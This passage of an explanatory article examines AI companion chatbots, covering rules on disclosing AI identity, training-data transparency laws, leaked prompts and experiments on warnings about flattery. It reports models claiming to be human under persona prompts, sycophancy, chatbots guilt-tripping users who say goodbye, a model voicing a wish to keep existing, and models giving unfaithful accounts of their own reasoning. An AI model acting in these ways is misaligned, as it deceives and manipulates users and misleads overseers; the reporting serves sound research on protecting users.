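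The rule covers direct questions such as "Are you a human?" It allows a chatbot to play a part, so a companion may answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" If the user pauses the role-play to check that she is talking to an AI, the model should confirm it and can then offer to continue. Because the rule applies only when a user asks, it doesn't interrupt people who are enjoying the fiction or give isolated users a reminder they didn't ask for.

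To find out how often existing models already did this, the researchers asked six models 20 versions of the question under 35 system prompts, ten times per combination, for a total of 7,000 text exchanges per model. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. GPT-4o also classified all the answers, including its own, and agreed with human judges on 99% of a sample of 200.

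| What the system prompt told the model | How often it said it was an AI, in text |
|---|---|
| To be a helpful assistant | Almost always for most models; clearly less often for Hume's EVI |
| To be a named person, such as a 28-year-old called Sarah | Under 50% for most models |
| To be that person and never break character | Less often still |
| To be that person and never say it is an AI | Under 1.5% for every model |

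The failures include vague answers as well as lies, and some of the lies were elaborate. One model playing Sarah giggled and called itself a "completely human friend". The last row shows that an operator who wanted to deceive people could do so with one sentence. The second row matters more for companion apps, because giving a chatbot a name and an age is an ordinary part of creating a companion. Those prompts did not tell the model to hide what it was. Longer character descriptions generally reduced disclosure further.

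Adding the instruction "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to prompts for GPT-4o and EVI helped only in some cases. When the prompt also told the model to conceal that it was an AI, the disclosure rate stayed below 25% and was often zero. The researchers recommend training models to be honest about being an AI regardless of the system prompt, or adding a filter that catches false answers. Someone who runs a freely downloadable model could still remove the filter or retrain the model.

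The test used single questions in English, and newer models may do better. GPT-4o disclosed more often in voice than in text, while the pattern for EVI was mixed, so results for one don't carry over to the other.

Even a model that always answered truthfully when asked whether it is an AI would protect only people who think to ask. Gausen and colleagues give the example of kidnapping scams that clone a relative's voice, where a frightened parent is unlikely to ask whether the caller is an AI. Users of AI companions could ask at any time, but most already know the answer. The proposal also doesn't require a model to mention that it is an AI when a user asks, "Do you feel lonely sometimes?" A companion could therefore follow the rule, answer that it is lonely whenever the user leaves, and make the user feel guilty about saying goodbye.

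## What do developers disclose about training data and the causes of behaviour?

Knowing that a chatbot is an AI doesn't explain why it pleads with users to stay. Companies publish documents that might explain this. European and Californian laws require them to describe their training data, and some also release system prompts, test results and rules for how their models should behave. The documents about training data reveal almost nothing about flattery or pleading. The clearest explanation of a chatbot's clingy behaviour comes from a leaked system prompt.

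### Two laws on training data

The EU's AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of the content it used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) introduced the standard form that companies must use. The summary must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning. Companies choose one of three broad ranges for the amount of text, name the large public datasets they used, describe the websites they copied, and state whether they trained on users' data or on text from other AI models.

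Developers don't have to give the exact mix of sources. The Commission also decided to keep confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". Explaining why a model flatters people requires that information, such as whether users' ratings decided which replies the model learned to give. The Commission intended the disclosures mainly for copyright holders and people whose personal data companies had collected, though it also mentions researchers who want to study the harms associated with a model's data.

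California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires AI developers to disclose information about their training data. The law was meant to let consumers compare AI systems and judge how far to trust them, according to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025). AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* lists the twelve items that developers must post on their websites, such as who owns the datasets and whether they contain personal information.

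Two of the items could reveal something about emotional behaviour. For labelled datasets, developers must describe the types of label, and a thumbs-up is a label. They must also explain why they modified their data, so a company that rewrote its training replies in a warmer tone might have to mention it. The law also covers companies that substantially modify another company's system, which could include a companion app that fine-tunes another developer's model. But developers need only provide a "high-level summary", and Parker points out in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* that the law doesn't define "high-level".

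### What companies have published

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its generative systems together, in general terms, in five short paragraphs. The company writes that its sources include information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". That could include thumbs-up ratings, but only a reader who already knew about them would guess it. OpenAI also writes that it uses "a variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy. Anthropic's first filing was also general and left out details of particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

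OpenAI wrote the seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) for the EU. It trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), and collected some of the data as late as August 2026. It may use people's ChatGPT conversations, subject to their privacy settings. OpenAI names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, which is a vast archive of web pages. A footnote in the Commission's notice describes a list of the domains that supplied the most content, but OpenAI instead gives categories, such as "community and general-interest sites".

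A reader couldn't learn from this disclosure why GPT-6 Astra might flatter someone or resist a goodbye. They could guess that the web pages included many affectionate farewells, but the same is true of every large language model's training text.

Two entries come closer. OpenAI used other models to write training examples for purposes including safety and instruction following. OpenAI and its contractors also created data to improve the model on "a wide variety of tasks". Neither entry mentions tone, emotional conversations or people's ratings of replies. OpenAI also says its disclosures about the data apply to all later releases of the model, so the summary might stay the same even if an update made GPT-6 Astra more flattering, as one did to GPT-4o in April 2025.

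Other companies' summaries vary in quality. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) used 242 checks to grade the first five they could find, in January 2026. The Swiss AI Initiative, a public research project, had the best summary, which covered its Apertus models and earned an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. The worst was a document for Microsoft's Phi-4, which Microsoft had not explicitly presented as an EU summary. In answer to a question about whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

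By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 public summaries of training data and listed 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and gives Anthropic's and Google's models similar grades. In August, the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no company had named the specific websites it crawled.

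These grades measure how well a company completed the form. Even a perfect summary would not explain what causes a plea, because the form has no field for how ratings shaped the model's replies. Companion apps are also mostly absent from the list. One exception is MiniMax, which makes Talkie, an app in De Freitas's audit. MiniMax has published a summary for its M3 model, but an app's users would also need to know which model it runs on and what instructions its characters receive.

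### Training on users' chats

A company that trains on users' conversations should disclose it in its privacy policy. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reviews 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. The evidence for Amazon came from a notice inside its chatbot, because its privacy policy didn't mention AI training. Anthropic had required users' permission, but announced in August 2025 that it would train on chats unless users opted out.

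The researchers had to look beyond the main policies for much of this information, and needed six documents to piece together OpenAI's practices. They found that only Anthropic and Google clearly stated that they trained on user feedback. OpenAI's policies in May 2025 did not specify whether it did. Yet that same month, OpenAI explained in a blog post that thumbs-up ratings had contributed to the flattery in GPT-4o, which is one of the few causes of flattery that a company has publicly identified.

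A user who found the right page could learn that her account of her divorce might help train a future model, but not whether the company rewarded sympathetic replies to stories like hers. King and colleagues left out smaller companies, so their results don't cover most companion apps, where people may confide more. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), an analysis of romantic AI platforms, argues that these apps need a different way of asking for consent, because users may be emotionally dependent when they agree and companies can't easily reverse the training afterwards.

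### Published rules and leaked instructions

Some developers publish the principles they want a model to follow. Anthropic said in an older notice that a written set of principles, which it calls a "constitution", guides the training of its Claude models. In the version released in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude should not flatter users or try to maximise engagement. It also wrote that if someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to.

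Such rules describe what a company intended, which may differ from what it achieved. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, has included a rule against sycophancy since February 2025. The company still released its flattering update to GPT-4o two months later, but the rule gave outsiders a public standard for judging the model.

A system prompt is closer to a cause, because an operator can delete a line and see how the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its own Claude apps. In one from 2025, Anthropic told Claude not to begin a reply by praising the user's question, which suggests that the model tended to do so. After OpenAI changed ChatGPT's prompt in April 2025, the programmer Simon Willison compared leaked copies of the two versions. OpenAI had told the model to match the user's "vibe" in the old version and to avoid "sycophantic flattery" in the new one.

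xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began publishing prompts for its Grok chatbot in May 2025. Two months later it launched Ani, an animated companion in the Grok app. A text soon circulated online that people had reportedly extracted from the app as Ani's instructions. It described her as the user's girlfriend, "crazy in love", codependent and extremely jealous, and told her to expect the user's undivided adoration. If a character with these instructions objected when a user said goodbye, nobody would need to search the training data for the likely reason.

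Leaked system prompts are imperfect evidence. People often obtain them by getting the model to repeat its prompt, and the model can garble or invent parts of the text. Several matching copies make such errors less likely, but they don't show how long the company used the prompt. Even an official copy would explain only part of a model's behaviour, since different models can reply differently to the same instructions.

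### System cards and the Chatbot Info Card

Developers also publish system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety tests. In October 2025, OpenAI reported results for emotional reliance, meaning signs of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of real-world relationships or obligations. On a set of difficult test conversations, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted about 97% of the time, compared with about 50% for the previous version. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. That would be about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it reported at the time.

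Readers can learn more about emotional risk from these figures than from any training-data summary, because the figures show how often a model misbehaves on a particular test and whether an update helped. However, OpenAI chose the conversations, defined the desired behaviour and used an automated grader, so a high score doesn't show how an independent audit would turn out. The scores also don't show whether the new version did better because OpenAI changed its ratings, its examples or something else.

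In July 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published voluntary guidelines for a "chatbot info card" intended for ordinary users. The minister who launched it compared it to a medicine label, according to The Star's *AI chatbot providers urged to display 'info cards'* (2026). The card should explain in plain language what the chatbot can do, how safe and reliable it is, how the company uses people's data and how to report a problem. IMDA suggests writing the card at about a secondary-school reading level and linking to it when someone first opens the chatbot.

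Unlike the EU, IMDA directly addresses emotional reliance. It suggests that companion apps explain how they avoid encouraging it, how they know their safeguards work and what risks remain. An app that did this might publish how often its characters plead with users who say goodbye. But the recommended minimum is only one concrete statement on each of the four topics. For safety, a companion app could meet that minimum by warning that its chatbot makes factual errors, without mentioning emotional reliance.

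An info card is also unlikely to reveal a character's instructions. IMDA says an app such as Character.ai could publish one card for all its characters, even though their creators give them different settings. IMDA doesn't expect companies to reveal proprietary details, or to vouch for another developer's model when they can't check the facts. Google and Meta are among the companies that plan to issue cards within a year, according to The Straits Times' *New transparency guidelines for GenAI chatbots*.

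### Can anyone trace a plea to its training data?

If a company released all its training data, a researcher could search it for "You're leaving already?" and would probably find the phrase in novels, film scripts and forum posts. In April 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released OLMoTrace, a tool that finds long word-for-word matches between a model's reply and its training data. It works on the institute's own open models and searches trillions of tokens within seconds.

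A match in OLMoTrace shows that a phrase in the model's reply also appears in the training data, but the tool's developers warn against reading matches as causes. A passage is a cause only if the model would have been less likely to write the reply without it. One novel among thousands with the same line may make no difference, while a story about a lonely robot could make pleading more likely even if it shares no phrase with the reply.

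The direct way to test a passage would be to remove it, train the model again and compare the replies. For a large model this costs far too much to repeat for each passage, so researchers estimate the result with a method known as influence functions. The estimate has roughly this form:

influence of passage z on reply y ≈ g(y) · H⁻¹ · g(z)

Here g(y) lists the small changes to the model's internal numbers that would make the reply more likely, and g(z) lists those that would make the passage more likely. If both lists change the numbers in similar directions, learning the passage also made the reply more likely. The term H⁻¹ corrects for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains each number.

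Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied this method to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). In one reply they studied, a chatbot expressed a wish to continue existing, which resembles a companion chatbot's plea. For a small model, the most influential training passages shared the words "continue existing" but were otherwise mostly unrelated to the reply. For the largest model, they involved survival and AIs with human-like emotions, and a search for matching words would have missed them.

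The method still can't explain a plea from a commercial chatbot. It requires access to the training data and the model's internal numbers, which outsiders rarely have for the most popular products. It estimates the effect of giving one passage slightly more weight, so it may not correctly predict what would happen if a developer removed every romantic novel. Grosse and colleagues also found that influence was spread over many passages. They studied text from the first stage of training, but later training on ratings may determine how often a model pleads.

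### Asking the chatbot

When asked why it wrote something, a chatbot can give a convincing explanation that leaves out the real cause. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed models a series of multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always A, then asked a new one. The models became more likely to choose A even when it was wrong, and they justified their choice with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern.

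The reasoning that some models write out before they answer can also misrepresent how they reached the answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. In another study that year, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers. It estimated the rough size of the sum and worked out the last digit separately, but when they asked for its method, it described the school method of carrying the one. Newer models may explain themselves more accurately, but their explanations still need checking against what changes their behaviour.

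A model learns from human writing what explanations usually look like, but it has no record of its own training. If a user asked an AI companion why it didn't want her to leave, it might answer that it cares about her, whether the cause was a line in its prompt or years of other users' ratings. A model can sometimes repeat its system prompt correctly, because the prompt is part of its input. But an operator can forbid this, as Ibrahim and colleagues did in their experiment on flattery.

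### Secrecy, privacy and access for researchers

Companies have reasons to disclose less than researchers would like. xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. xAI also argues that the law violates its right to free speech. A federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by a group that supports the law. xAI appealed, and the appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

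Companies have a fairly strong argument for keeping a carefully chosen mix of training data secret, because a competitor could copy it. The argument is weaker for an instruction that a character should be jealous, because anyone could write one and publishing it would mainly harm the company's reputation. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), about a brief it filed in support of transparency, argues that disclosure laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. With datasets of trillions of tokens, people would have to rely on researchers and journalists for that help.

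Privacy is a better reason to withhold some data. A dataset of conversations that users rated highly could contain accounts of illness, affairs and grief, and removing the names would not always hide who wrote them. Instead of releasing the conversations, companies could publish only totals or let approved researchers run tests on the data without copying it.

Researchers could also learn a lot from the reward model that a developer used in training, without seeing any real conversations. They could compare its scores for "You're leaving already?" and "Good night, sleep well" in thousands of invented conversations. Suppose the plea scored half a point higher on average and the developer trained with a β of 2 in the formula that Shapira and colleagues use. The odds of a plea would rise by a factor of e, about 2.7. A model that pleaded after 10% of goodbyes before this training would then plead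 after about 23%.

That calculation treats every goodbye alike and allows only two possible replies, so researchers would need to check its prediction. They could do this by comparing copies of the model from before and after each stage of training. If pleading appeared only after the stage that used ratings, something in that stage must have contributed. The company would not have to publish its training data, but it would have to give researchers access to models it normally keeps private.

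### What companies could disclose now

An operator could already disclose the text that went into a particular reply, including the system prompt, the character's description and any stored notes about the user. It could also run the same conversation a hundred times with one of these and a hundred times without it, and report how often the chatbot pleaded. If pleas fell from 60 to 5 when the operator removed the word "jealous", it could say with some confidence that the word was a cause.

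A developer could disclose which ratings it used, how much weight it gave them, whether it trained the model to sound warm, and which measures of success it used to decide what to release. The developer already knows what it decided, so reporting this requires no new science. Establishing how much each decision affected the model is harder, because the developer has to train comparison versions.

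Nobody can yet reliably identify which training texts led a chatbot to make a particular plea, or how much each stage of training contributed to it. A developer therefore could not know that a notice such as "Our chatbot wrote this because of romantic novels" was true. If it had run the relevant tests, it could support a statement such as "We rewarded replies that users rated highly, and in our tests the chatbot then pleaded more often."

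## Does it help to explain how a chatbot was trained?

The few experiments that come close to testing whether explaining a chatbot's training protects users have had mixed results. Adults who read how a companion chatbot had learned to talk liked it slightly more, while children who repeatedly heard that a robot couldn't think or feel trusted it less.

### An explanation that made a chatbot more likeable

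*Transparency Enhances Positive Perceptions of Social Artificial Intelligence* (Xu, Bradford and Garg, 2023) reports the closest test of a training disclosure. The researchers showed 914 American adults three short text conversations between Casey, a user, and Neo, a companion chatbot. Casey and Neo were invented, but the researchers based the conversations on three months of their own chats with Replika and a similar app, and picked moments likely to provoke a reaction. In one, Neo tells Casey, "I can see what you see. I'm always with you." In another, Casey is grieving for a grandmother, and Neo's offer of a hug makes things worse.

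Participants first read one of five introductions, chosen at random. Four groups learned that Neo was a chatbot. Their introductions called it either Casey's "AI friend" or an app on Casey's phone, with or without an explanation of how it worked. The fifth group read that Neo was a human friend from a chatroom.

According to the explanation, Neo had learned from a huge amount of text which words tend to appear together, and this allowed it to "mimic human conversation". It had also learned which words and emojis signal which emotions. The rest of the explanation was mostly about privacy. Neo used only what people told it in the chat, kept facts such as their hobbies on a secure computer, and did not record medical information or track anyone's location.

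After the conversations, participants rated statements about Neo from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). The "friend" and "app" descriptions made no significant difference, so the table combines them.

| What the researchers measured | One of the statements | Chatbot, no explanation | Chatbot, with explanation | Supposed human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creepiness | "Neo's behaviors freak me out." | 2.63 | 2.51 | 2.65 |
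| Liking | "Neo can make a good companion." | 2.98 | 3.09 | 2.85 |
| Social intelligence | "Neo shows the right emotion at the right time." | 3.13 | 3.21 | 3.06 |
| Agency | "It seems like Neo talks to Casey because Neo wants to." | 3.25 | 3.27 | 3.39 |

The explanation made Neo seem less creepy, more likeable and more socially intelligent. These effects are statistically significant but tiny (effect sizes of about 0.1). If the explanation had no effect, differences this large would still turn up between 2 and 4 times in 100, so a repeat of the experiment might not find all three.

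Xu and her co-authors want people to view companion chatbots positively, and they present the result as a reason for companies to be open. But a disclosure meant to protect people from manipulation should make them warier, and this one made them slightly less wary. It also raised Neo's perceived social intelligence most among people who knew least about AI, who presumably need protection more than experts do.

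The result for agency may matter more, because a plea such as "I need you!" relies on the impression that the chatbot is an agent. The explanation did not weaken that impression. People who had just read that Neo imitates conversation by learning word patterns still tended to agree that it seemed to have opinions, a personality and a wish to talk to Casey.

People's ratings of their own understanding also rose, from 15.0 to 16.7 out of 20, an effect size of about 0.5. The researchers didn't test whether people actually understood more, and nothing in the explanation would have helped them predict when Neo might flatter Casey or plead with Casey to stay.

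None of this refutes the argument for disclosure. Participants read somebody else's chats, so they had no attachment to Neo and no decision to make. Neo never tried to sell Casey anything or prolong a conversation, and the researchers measured opinions, not resistance to pressure. More than half of the participants also said they worked in computing or AI, which makes the sample unrepresentative of the public.

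The explanation was reassuring, and some of that reassurance may have been justified. Neo's message about seeing what Casey sees sounds like spying, and several of the creepiness statements were about being watched or having one's information stalked. People who learned that Neo had access only to what Casey typed had good reason to find it less creepy. But the explanation left out what the developer had rewarded during training. If it had mentioned that affectionate replies earned higher ratings from users, people might have interpreted Neo's affection quite differently.

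### Explaining what a machine lacks

Children trusted a robot less when an adult told them what it could not do. In *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) had 144 Dutch children aged 8 and 9 spend about 12 minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot that played a guessing game, told a story and danced. An experimenter sat beside each child and interrupted 14 times. She explained what the robot lacked to half the children, and made harmless remarks of the same length to the rest, about things like fairytales and football.

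After Nao asked for the child's favourite colour, for example, she explained that "machines don't like or dislike anything". In one demonstration, she turned Nao to face the wrong way, and it carried on talking as if nothing had happened.

On a five-point scale, the children's belief that Nao was alive was 2.95 after the harmless remarks and 1.79 after the explanations. Anthropomorphism fell from 3.53 to 1.60 on one measure and from 3.53 to 2.22 on another. Trust fell from 4.33 to 3.89, an effect size of nearly 0.6.

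The largest of these drops partly reflects children repeating what they had just heard. One question in the first measure of anthropomorphism was whether Nao could think for itself, and the experimenter had told the children that it couldn't. The researchers expected this problem and included the second measure as a check. For that measure, children placed Nao on a nine-point line between a picture of people and a picture of a machine. The explanations moved it only from 5.0 to 6.0, still nearer the middle than the machine.

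Children's closeness to Nao, which covered statements such as "Nao is a friend", was 3.89 without the explanations and 3.75 with them, a gap that could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues therefore overstate the result somewhat when they cite it as evidence that such explanations make children like a robot less. A modest effect is still possible, since a study of this size would miss a true difference that small about four times in five. Still, many children who knew that Nao couldn't like them back continued to regard it as a friend. Van Straten and her co-authors point out that children of this age also feel close to television characters and imaginary companions.

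In a later experiment with 276 children aged 8 to 10, *Transparent robots* (2023) did find a drop in closeness. Children who heard the robot itself say that it was a machine without human psychological capacities felt less close to it, and trusted it less, than children who did not. The admission may have had more force coming from the robot, or the larger sample may have made a small effect easier to detect. Distinguishing these explanations would require an experiment that varied the speaker and kept the words the same.

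The explanation of Neo described its capacities, such as recognising emotions, and people came away more impressed, whereas the children in the two robot experiments learned what the robot lacked. Xu and colleagues suggest that this difference explains the opposite results, and older research gives the idea some support. In three earlier studies that van Straten and colleagues review, adults showed children how a robot worked, let them control it or introduced it as a machine. The children still attributed feelings or thoughts to it, or enjoyed its company, much as before. A child can believe that a robot is a machine and also that it has a mind, so learning how it works may not settle whether it feels anything.

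The same could be true of adults and chatbots. "It learned to recognise sadness from millions of messages" doesn't contradict the belief that a companion cares, but "it won't notice that you have gone" does. No experiment has compared these two statements. The existing studies also differ in participants' age, how often they heard the explanation, and whether they met the machine themselves, and any of these differences could explain the results.

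Telling lonely users what a companion does while they are away could hurt them, as critics fear New York's reminders could, but the explanation doesn't have to make claims about feelings. For example, if the app runs no process between messages, the operator can tell users that the companion isn't waiting for them.

### Showing people the training data

A company could show people some of the training data instead of explaining the training in words. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, tested this with 430 people and an invented system said to recognise emotions in photographs of faces. Before seeing what the system could do, participants looked at a sample of its training pictures. One version of the sample had only correct labels, while the other had wrong labels on half the pictures, with smiling people labelled as sad and vice versa.

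Participants rated the correctly labelled data 3.15 points more credible than the mislabelled data on a seven-point scale, and those who found the data credible trusted the system more. Ordinary users can evidently judge training data when the errors are as obvious as a smiling face labelled "sad". But every participant saw a data sample, so the experiment can't show whether the correctly labelled sample raised trust or the mislabelled one lowered it.

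Some participants then saw the system correctly identify the emotions of two white people and misidentify those of two Black people. After that, credible data no longer made them think the system more competent, but it still made them feel more attached to the system and more willing to follow its judgements. Chen and Sundar estimate that correct labels, by making the data seem more credible, raised these two ratings by 1.1 to 1.8 points. They worry that this could lead people to trust the system too much. For a companion chatbot, the equivalent would be a notice that "licensed therapists reviewed our training conversations", which might be true and might also make users more forgiving when the chatbot guilt-trips them.

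People are much worse at spotting a pattern that runs through the whole dataset. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), by Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar, reports three experiments with 769 people and a similar system. In some versions, every happy face in the training data was white and every sad face was Black, so the system would probably confuse race with emotion. Most participants saw no bias, "even when it was staring them in the face", as Sundar said in Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. They noticed it mainly when they saw the system make biased mistakes. Black participants were more likely to see a problem in the data, especially when the unhappy faces were Black.

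The causes of emotional manipulation would be even harder to spot. No single affectionate message in a training set looks like a mistake, so users would have to work out what a model might learn from thousands of them. The summaries that companies now publish don't even include the messages. These experiments suggest that users would learn more from examples of what the chatbot does, such as its replies to a hundred goodbyes.

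### Lessons, explanations and visible "thinking"

Schools and companies can also teach people about AI in general rather than about one product. The results so far are mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. A preprint by Puppart and Aru (2025) reports that a short lesson did not reduce people's over-reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT. These results may not conflict, because someone can learn to use a chatbot more thoughtfully and still fail to catch its errors.

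Neither lesson was about emotional pressure. A user who feels guilty about leaving has no answer to look up, unlike a student who doubts what a chatbot said.

Explaining an AI system's advice can make people follow it too readily. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju in which people decided on loan applications with an AI's help. Explanations given through conversation helped people understand the system better and trust it more than conventional explanations did, but also led them to rely on it more when they shouldn't have.

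Cox and colleagues tested a newer kind of explanation, the "thinking" that many chatbots display before they answer. They asked 234 Americans to describe a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them, and GPT-4o replied to each description with brief advice. One group saw only the advice. The other two first saw five seconds of "thinking", which was about being empathetic and non-judgmental for one group and about relying on expert knowledge for the other. GPT-4o received the same instructions for writing the advice in all three groups.

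People who saw the caring "thoughts" rated the chatbot's empathy at 55.6 out of 100, compared with 45.8 among people who saw none. They also rated it 0.7 points warmer on a seven-point scale. The expert "thoughts" raised ratings of understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6. Neither version clearly increased people's wish to use the chatbot again.

The researchers produced the "thoughts" by asking GPT-4o to write a sentence or two about its values and intentions, so the text revealed nothing about how the chatbot had produced its advice. Many participants still took the "thoughts" as a sign of effort or care. One wrote that they "let me be more open with it", and another that the pause made the conversation feel "more real and human". Others found the display patronising or fake, and some were let down when bland advice followed promising thoughts.

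The reasoning that some commercial models display is closer to the process that produces their answers, though it can also omit the real cause. But users can't easily distinguish it from scripted text, and an operator that wanted to keep a user talking could display "I want this person to feel safe with me" before every plea to stay. Such a line looks like disclosure, but it affects the user more like a friendly tone of voice would.

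### How to test it against manipulation

These experiments measured liking, trust, perceived bias or reliance on advice, but none tested whether learning about a chatbot's training helps people resist emotional manipulation. A direct test could combine the farewell experiments with the better features of the robot study.

Researchers would recruit regular users of companion chatbots and randomly assign each to read one of several texts of equal length:

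- an unrelated text about, say, the history of the telephone
- an account of how the chatbot learned language and emotional cues, without the promises about privacy
- an account of what it lacks, such as any activity between messages
- an account of what its developer rewarded, such as replies that users rated highly, and how this changed its behaviour

The last account would have to be true, so the researchers would need to train a model on ratings themselves and check that it pleaded more often afterwards. Another group could read a warning that describes the behaviour without explaining it, to test whether the explanation adds anything.

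Participants would then chat for several days and leave whenever they liked. When they said goodbye, the chatbot would answer with either a plea or a neutral farewell, chosen at random. The researchers need both because an explanation might simply make the chatbot less interesting, so that people leave sooner whatever it writes. To separate the two effects, they would calculate

protection = (messages after a plea − messages after a neutral goodbye, without the explanation) − (the same difference, with the explanation)

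In the experiment with Jessie, the claim of being hurt added 0.93 − 0.23 = 0.70 messages. An explanation that cut this to 0.35 would have removed half of the effect.

That claim had an effect size of 0.43. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an explanation had halved the effect, researchers would need roughly 2,700 participants to test one explanation against the unrelated text. For the hint about "one more thing", which had an effect size of 1.31, they would need about 300. The smaller experiment would be less informative, though, because the hint works through curiosity, which doesn't depend on believing that the chatbot has feelings.

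The researchers should also repeat the goodbyes a few weeks later. The children in the robot study heard 14 remarks in 12 minutes and answered questions straight afterwards. But a user might read about a chatbot's training once, when she installs the app, and not face a plea until months later.

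## Does it help to reveal a chatbot's flattery, hidden aims or tactics?

In 2026, three experiments tested notices about how a chatbot tends to behave or what it was instructed to achieve. A warning about flattery made little or no difference to how people judged their own quarrels. Showing people that a chatbot had been instructed to change their minds halved its effect on their opinions. Marking a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation cut its effect by more than three quarters.

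These results could mean that notices protect people better when they reveal more. But the three chatbots also tried to influence people in different ways and about different things, which may explain part of the gap.

### Warnings about flattery

People in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues spent eight rounds of chat discussing a real conflict from their own lives, such as one about leaving someone out or interfering in someone else's business, with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. The researchers randomly divided the 2,610 participants into four groups. The first group saw no banner above the chat, and the second saw the identity disclosure "This chatbot is AI, not human." The third saw a behaviour warning that the chatbot was an AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth saw the same warning with an added statement that this harms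 people's relationships and well-being. Each banner stayed on screen throughout the conversation.

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and their own part in the conflict. They also rated how far they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. The table gives the effect size for each banner compared with no banner. "Unclear" means the difference could easily be due to chance.

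| What people rated | "This chatbot is AI, not human." | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | Unclear | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Unclear | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Its objectivity | Unclear | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| The quality of its replies | Unclear | Unclear | −0.14 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Unclear | −0.15 | −0.11 |
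| Feeling understood and cared for | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Feeling in the right | Unclear (−0.05) | Unclear (−0.08) | Unclear (−0.09) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | Unclear (+0.03) | Unclear (+0.06) | Unclear (−0.01) |

The identity disclosure had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. The warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot slightly less. Even the largest of these effects was small. A random person who saw no banner would rate the chatbot's morals higher than a random person who saw the warning about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if the warning had no effect. The warnings did not clearly make people less sure that they had been in the right or more willing to apologise.

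Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a flattering chatbot but not how much it influences them, but their experiment rules out only a large reduction in influence, not a modest one. The warnings lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's sense of being in the right by 0.08 or 0.09, and such a small difference could easily be chance. For the sense of being in the right, the confidence intervals extend to a reduction of 0.19 for the shorter warning and 0.20 for the longer one. Both intervals include reductions of 0.15, which the researchers had decided in advance would be large enough to matter.

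Everyone in this experiment talked to a flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show what share of the flattery's effect a warning removed. In earlier experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed their own conflict with a flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who talked to a critical one. If the standard deviation of these ratings is 1.5 points, an effect of 0.20 standard deviations would be 0.3 points, so even on this generous reading, a warning would leave most of the one-point gap.

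The researchers did not test why the flattery still influenced people despite the warnings. They suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, which the warnings did not clearly reduce, or that people don't apply a general warning to themselves. In preventive health, people tend to act on a risk only when they feel personally exposed to it. A user could believe the banner and still think the chatbot was right to agree with her.

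They also suggest that a false sense of understanding makes people rely on the system more. This fits the results less well, because people who saw the warnings trusted the chatbot's performance slightly less and were less inclined to use it again.

Warnings about flattery may also fail in political discussions. Marvel and Ju (2026), cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, found that warnings did not reduce the overconfidence that flattering chatbots cause in these discussions. If so, the problem extends beyond personal quarrels, where people's pride is at stake.

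### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

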